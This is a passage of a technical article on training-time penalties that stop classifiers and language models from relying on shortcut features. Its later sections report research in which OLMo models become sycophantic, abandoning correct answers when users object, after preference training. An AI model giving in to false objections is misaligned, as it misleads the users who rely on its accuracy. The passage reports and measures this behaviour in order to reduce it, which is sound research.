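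| Skin lesions, hidden message | 76.2% | 74.3% | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| Everyday objects, timestamp | 68.7% | 68.5% | 43.5% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour, shirt collar | 93.7% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% |

Across these four tasks and three network designs, the penalty raised accuracy on biased images by 9.8 to 27.9 percentage points. It gave the highest accuracy on those images in all twelve cases, once in a tie, but some of the leads were too small to be reliable, especially for hair colour. The largest drop in accuracy on clean images was 5.5 points, for skin lesions on EfficientNet-B0. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such drops occur when the artefact shares directions with useful features. In their tests, raising λ improved accuracy on biased images up to a point, then lowered it.

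They also tested the method of Ross and colleagues, which penalises gradients at pixels marked as irrelevant. It helped with timestamps and collars, which occupy a definite part of the image. It did not reduce VGG-16's reliance on brightness, because brightness affects every pixel, leaving no irrelevant region to mark. The pixel method also increased VGG-16's training time by about 73%, compared with 20% for the penalty along a direction.

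The single-class version is useful when a feature is a shortcut for one class but evidence for another. Half the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish, had a timestamp. VGG-16 recognises digital clocks, another class, partly by similar features. Methods that suppressed the timestamp direction for every class made the network less accurate on digital clocks and other classes whose scores respond to timestamps. Penalising only the tench score left accuracy on those classes almost unchanged.

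A designer can also restrict the penalty to certain inputs. Fel and colleagues applied it only when a chosen sparse autoencoder latent was active. In one test, they trained a classifier to recognise golf balls by relying on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise, a rule that a linear classifier could not follow. In images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the trained classifier's golf-ball score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%.

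### Why a fixed direction stops working

Dreyer and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed so that *v* would keep representing the artefact. If the embedding model is trained together with the classifier, it can start representing the feature along another direction, which the penalty does not cover.

The two-feature example shows how this happens. The embedding is (core feature, shortcut), and a very strong penalty on *v* = (0, 1) gives the classifier the weights (0.5, 0). Now let the embedding model train too, and suppose that it can add *a* times the shortcut to the first coordinate:

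*x* = (core + *a* × shortcut, shortcut)

The classifier's second weight stays at zero, so the penalty is zero for any *a*. But the score is now 0.5 × core + 0.5*a* × shortcut, so it changes with the shortcut whenever *a* is not zero.

Increasing *a* reduces the loss from the first step of training because it adds some of the shortcut to the score, and the shortcut is positively correlated with the classifier's error. At *a* = 0 that error is *y* − 0.5 × core, and its average product with the shortcut is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If training continues until the loss stops falling, *a* reaches 2.22 and the first weight falls to 0.265. The score is then 0.265 × core + 0.588 × shortcut, the same as in ordinary training, and worst-group accuracy is back to 11% even though *w*·*v* is still zero.

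Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this for a two-layer linear model in which a projection removes the original direction, which is the limit of a very strong penalty. The new representation of the shortcut grows along the direction that the classifier already uses to read the core features. This growth starts at a rate proportional to the correlation between the classifier's errors and the shortcut. That rate doesn't depend on how much of the new representation already exists, so even a perfect estimate of *v* doesn't delay the growth. In the deeper networks used for language models, training gives every layer below the penalty the same push to rebuild the shortcut.

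If the core features fit the labels without error, the shortcut has nothing left to explain and the push disappears. The push is also weaker when a core feature can substitute for the shortcut. In the linear model, when the two have a correlation of 0.95, training first recovers most of the lost fit through both features, then shifts weight back to the shortcut. Stopping between these phases recovers about 98% of the lost fit with 53% of the original reliance on the shortcut. A short fine-tuning run may therefore keep some of the benefit of a fixed direction that a long run would lose.

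### Recomputing the direction during training

Periodically recomputing *v* from the current embeddings fixes this. In the example, after *a* reaches 2.22, changing the shortcut moves the embedding along (2.22, 1). A strong penalty on this new direction leads to weights proportional to (1, −2.22). The shortcut's two contributions then cancel, so the score again depends only on the core feature.

Fel and colleagues tested this on their perfectly confounded bird images. They trained all of DINOv2 together with a small nonlinear classifier, and recomputed the background direction from the same 64 pairs of images every 100 training steps. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with a penalty at the final layer, depending on the form of the penalty. Each group has 128 test images, so the penalties differ from each other by only a few images. The improvement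 over ordinary training is far too large to be chance.

With a fixed direction, the penalty still improved worst-group accuracy at first, but the background's actual direction moved steadily away from the penalised one. A higher learning rate speeds up this movement, so the direction needs to be recomputed more often. In an experiment with ten runs per setting, when the researchers recomputed *v* every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they recomputed it every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background increased again between updates, and accuracy dropped sharply for a while after each update.

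Recomputing *v* requires the example texts, so the designer has to keep the edited pairs and pass them through the current model each time. Vectors from a sparse autoencoder also become outdated, and retraining the autoencoder every 50 steps would be impractical. But the designer could use the latents once, on the original embeddings, to decide which texts contain the feature, and then recompute the difference between the mean embeddings of texts with and without it during training.

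Very frequent updates can cause a different problem. Fel and colleagues trained a small artificial network while repeatedly projecting out the shortcut's current direction. When they updated the projection at least every ten steps, the network stopped representing the shortcut along any direction and began to represent the product of the shortcut and a core feature. Suppose the core feature *c* and the shortcut *s* are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The product *cs* then averages zero whether *s* is 1 or −1, so the difference of means does not reveal the shortcut. A later nonlinear layer can still recover *s* by combining *cs* with *c*.

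In that network, accuracy after a fresh projection was 80%, close to the best possible with the shortcut and well above the 65% possible without it. This was a single run with projection instead of a penalty, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. With a linear classifier directly on top, the product was useless and accuracy fell to 50%. A designer with a nonlinear classifier should therefore check edited pairs as well as the penalty term.

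The choice of layer also affects the result. When Fel and colleagues moved the penalty from DINOv2's last layer to its ninth, worst-group accuracy was between 85.9% and 93.8%. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for learning a shortcut in image models, and that each layer's contribution varies with the dataset and network design. Designers probably can't choose one layer in advance that is safe for every task.

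### When gradient and gradient times input differ

Some of the penalties in these experiments multiply the gradient by the embedding's own component along *v*. The simplest is called gradient times input:

(∇*s*(*x*)·*v*)²(*x*·*v*)²

For a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, the two forms differ only in the scale of λ. If the embedding model is also being trained, the penalty can be reduced by shrinking either *w*·*v* or *x*·*v*. Suppose that *w*·*v* = 1 and *x*·*v* is 1 or −1. Cutting *w*·*v* to 0.1 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.01, and the classifier largely stops using the feature. Shrinking *x*·*v* to a tenth of its size reduces the penalty by the same amount, but does so because the embedding model largely stops representing the feature along *v*.

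The plain gradient penalty does not reward shrinking the component, because *x*·*v* does not appear in it. However, training can lower this penalty without reducing the component's effect on the score. If the embedding model makes the component ten times as large and the classifier makes its weight on the component a tenth as large, the score and gradient times input stay the same, but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its previous value.

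On the bird images, the plain gradient penalty left the embeddings of birds on land and on water clearly separated. With gradient times input and a recomputed direction, the two groups' average embeddings merged within each class of bird. Fel and colleagues then weakened the training signal that passes through *x*·*v*. The embedding model kept representing the background when the signal was below a critical strength, but abruptly stopped above it. This critical strength was lower when λ was larger. Blocking the signal entirely lets a designer use gradient times input and still keep the feature in the embeddings, for example because another classifier needs it.

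### Penalising sycophancy in a language model

The largest test on language models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced one form of it to the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, then challenged its correct answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate, the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer, rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

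In about half of these pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one by the same measure. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses produced 0.6%. Yet the responses looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false objection. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy.

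This makes it a demanding test for the penalty, because there are no obvious bad examples to delete or rebalance. The test was possible because Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes its preference data and intermediate versions of its models.

Preference training can be written as a classification task. For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the score is

*s* = β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]

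Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π₀ is that probability before preference training, and β is a constant. Training minimises the logistic loss on this score, so it makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. This method is called direct preference optimisation. Fel and colleagues used a version that adjusts for response length.

They added a penalty on how much *s* depends on a sycophancy direction in the model's own embeddings. To find the direction, they took conversations in which a user objects to an answer and wrote two replies to each, one that apologises and changes the answer and one that keeps it. The direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of the two kinds of reply, computed before preference training. They checked the direction by adding it to or subtracting it from the model's internal state, which moved the sycophancy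 rate anywhere between 0% and 90%. A random direction could lower the rate only to 43%.

Fel and colleagues then trained on the 124,942 single-turn pairs from the two Qwen models, applying the gradient-times-input penalty at layer 17 of 32. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the average score on six benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, was close to the score after ordinary preference training. Raising λ reduced sycophancy further but lowered benchmark scores somewhat. The penalty worked similarly on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, and the best λ was between 0.1 and 1 at every size. The evidence is least precise for the largest model, whose sycophancy rises less in ordinary preference training.

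Several other methods did worse:

- Filtering out 30,000 pairs, lowering the reward for responses that activate the direction, and using prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour during training all reduced sycophancy only by giving up benchmark gains. Lowering the learning rate had much the same effect.
- Adding the sycophancy direction to the model's internal state during training gave a better balance, but not as good as the penalty's.
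- Penalties based on noise and on swapping components also failed, although for a linear classifier they are equivalent to gradient times input.

Fel and colleagues suspect that the noise and swapping penalties need some visible sign of the behaviour in the training texts, whereas gradient times input changes the direction of the weight updates. When they copied layers from the penalised model into the ordinarily trained one, five consecutive layers ending at or just after the penalised layer accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while single layers above it contributed nothing. The penalty therefore seems to have mainly changed the embeddings the model produces, rather than how later layers use them. Gradient times input cannot work this way when the embeddings are fixed.

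A fixed direction also worked here, unlike on the bird images. The sycophancy direction drifted, but most of its length stayed along the original direction, perhaps because the run lasted only 975 steps. The AUC of the detector fixed before training fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe remained perfect, so a designer who relies on such a detector may need to refit it after training.

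The sycophancy measure includes only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so a model that never changed its answer would score 0%, the best possible score. A better test would add conversations in which the first answer is wrong and the user is right to object. The conversations used to find the direction also closely resemble those used to measure the result, so the reduction may not extend to other forms of sycophancy, such as flattery or agreement with a user's opinions.

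The authors also have a commercial interest. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is adding related methods for shaping training to its product, Silico. Independent replication would be valuable and should be feasible, since the models, preference data and code are public.

A simpler remedy for this problem may be to take preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, as Blank and colleagues suggest. They propose, for instance, having a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models. The half of OLMo's data that Ai2 produced with such a pool caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy. This remedy requires control over the data and knowledge of which behaviour to balance, while the penalty works on data that already exist.

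*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method for designers who don't know the unwanted feature. The method infers the feature's direction from how fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so nobody has to label texts for the shortcut. It then alters the weight updates but leaves the feature in the embeddings, so the model can still use what it learned about the feature before fine-tuning.
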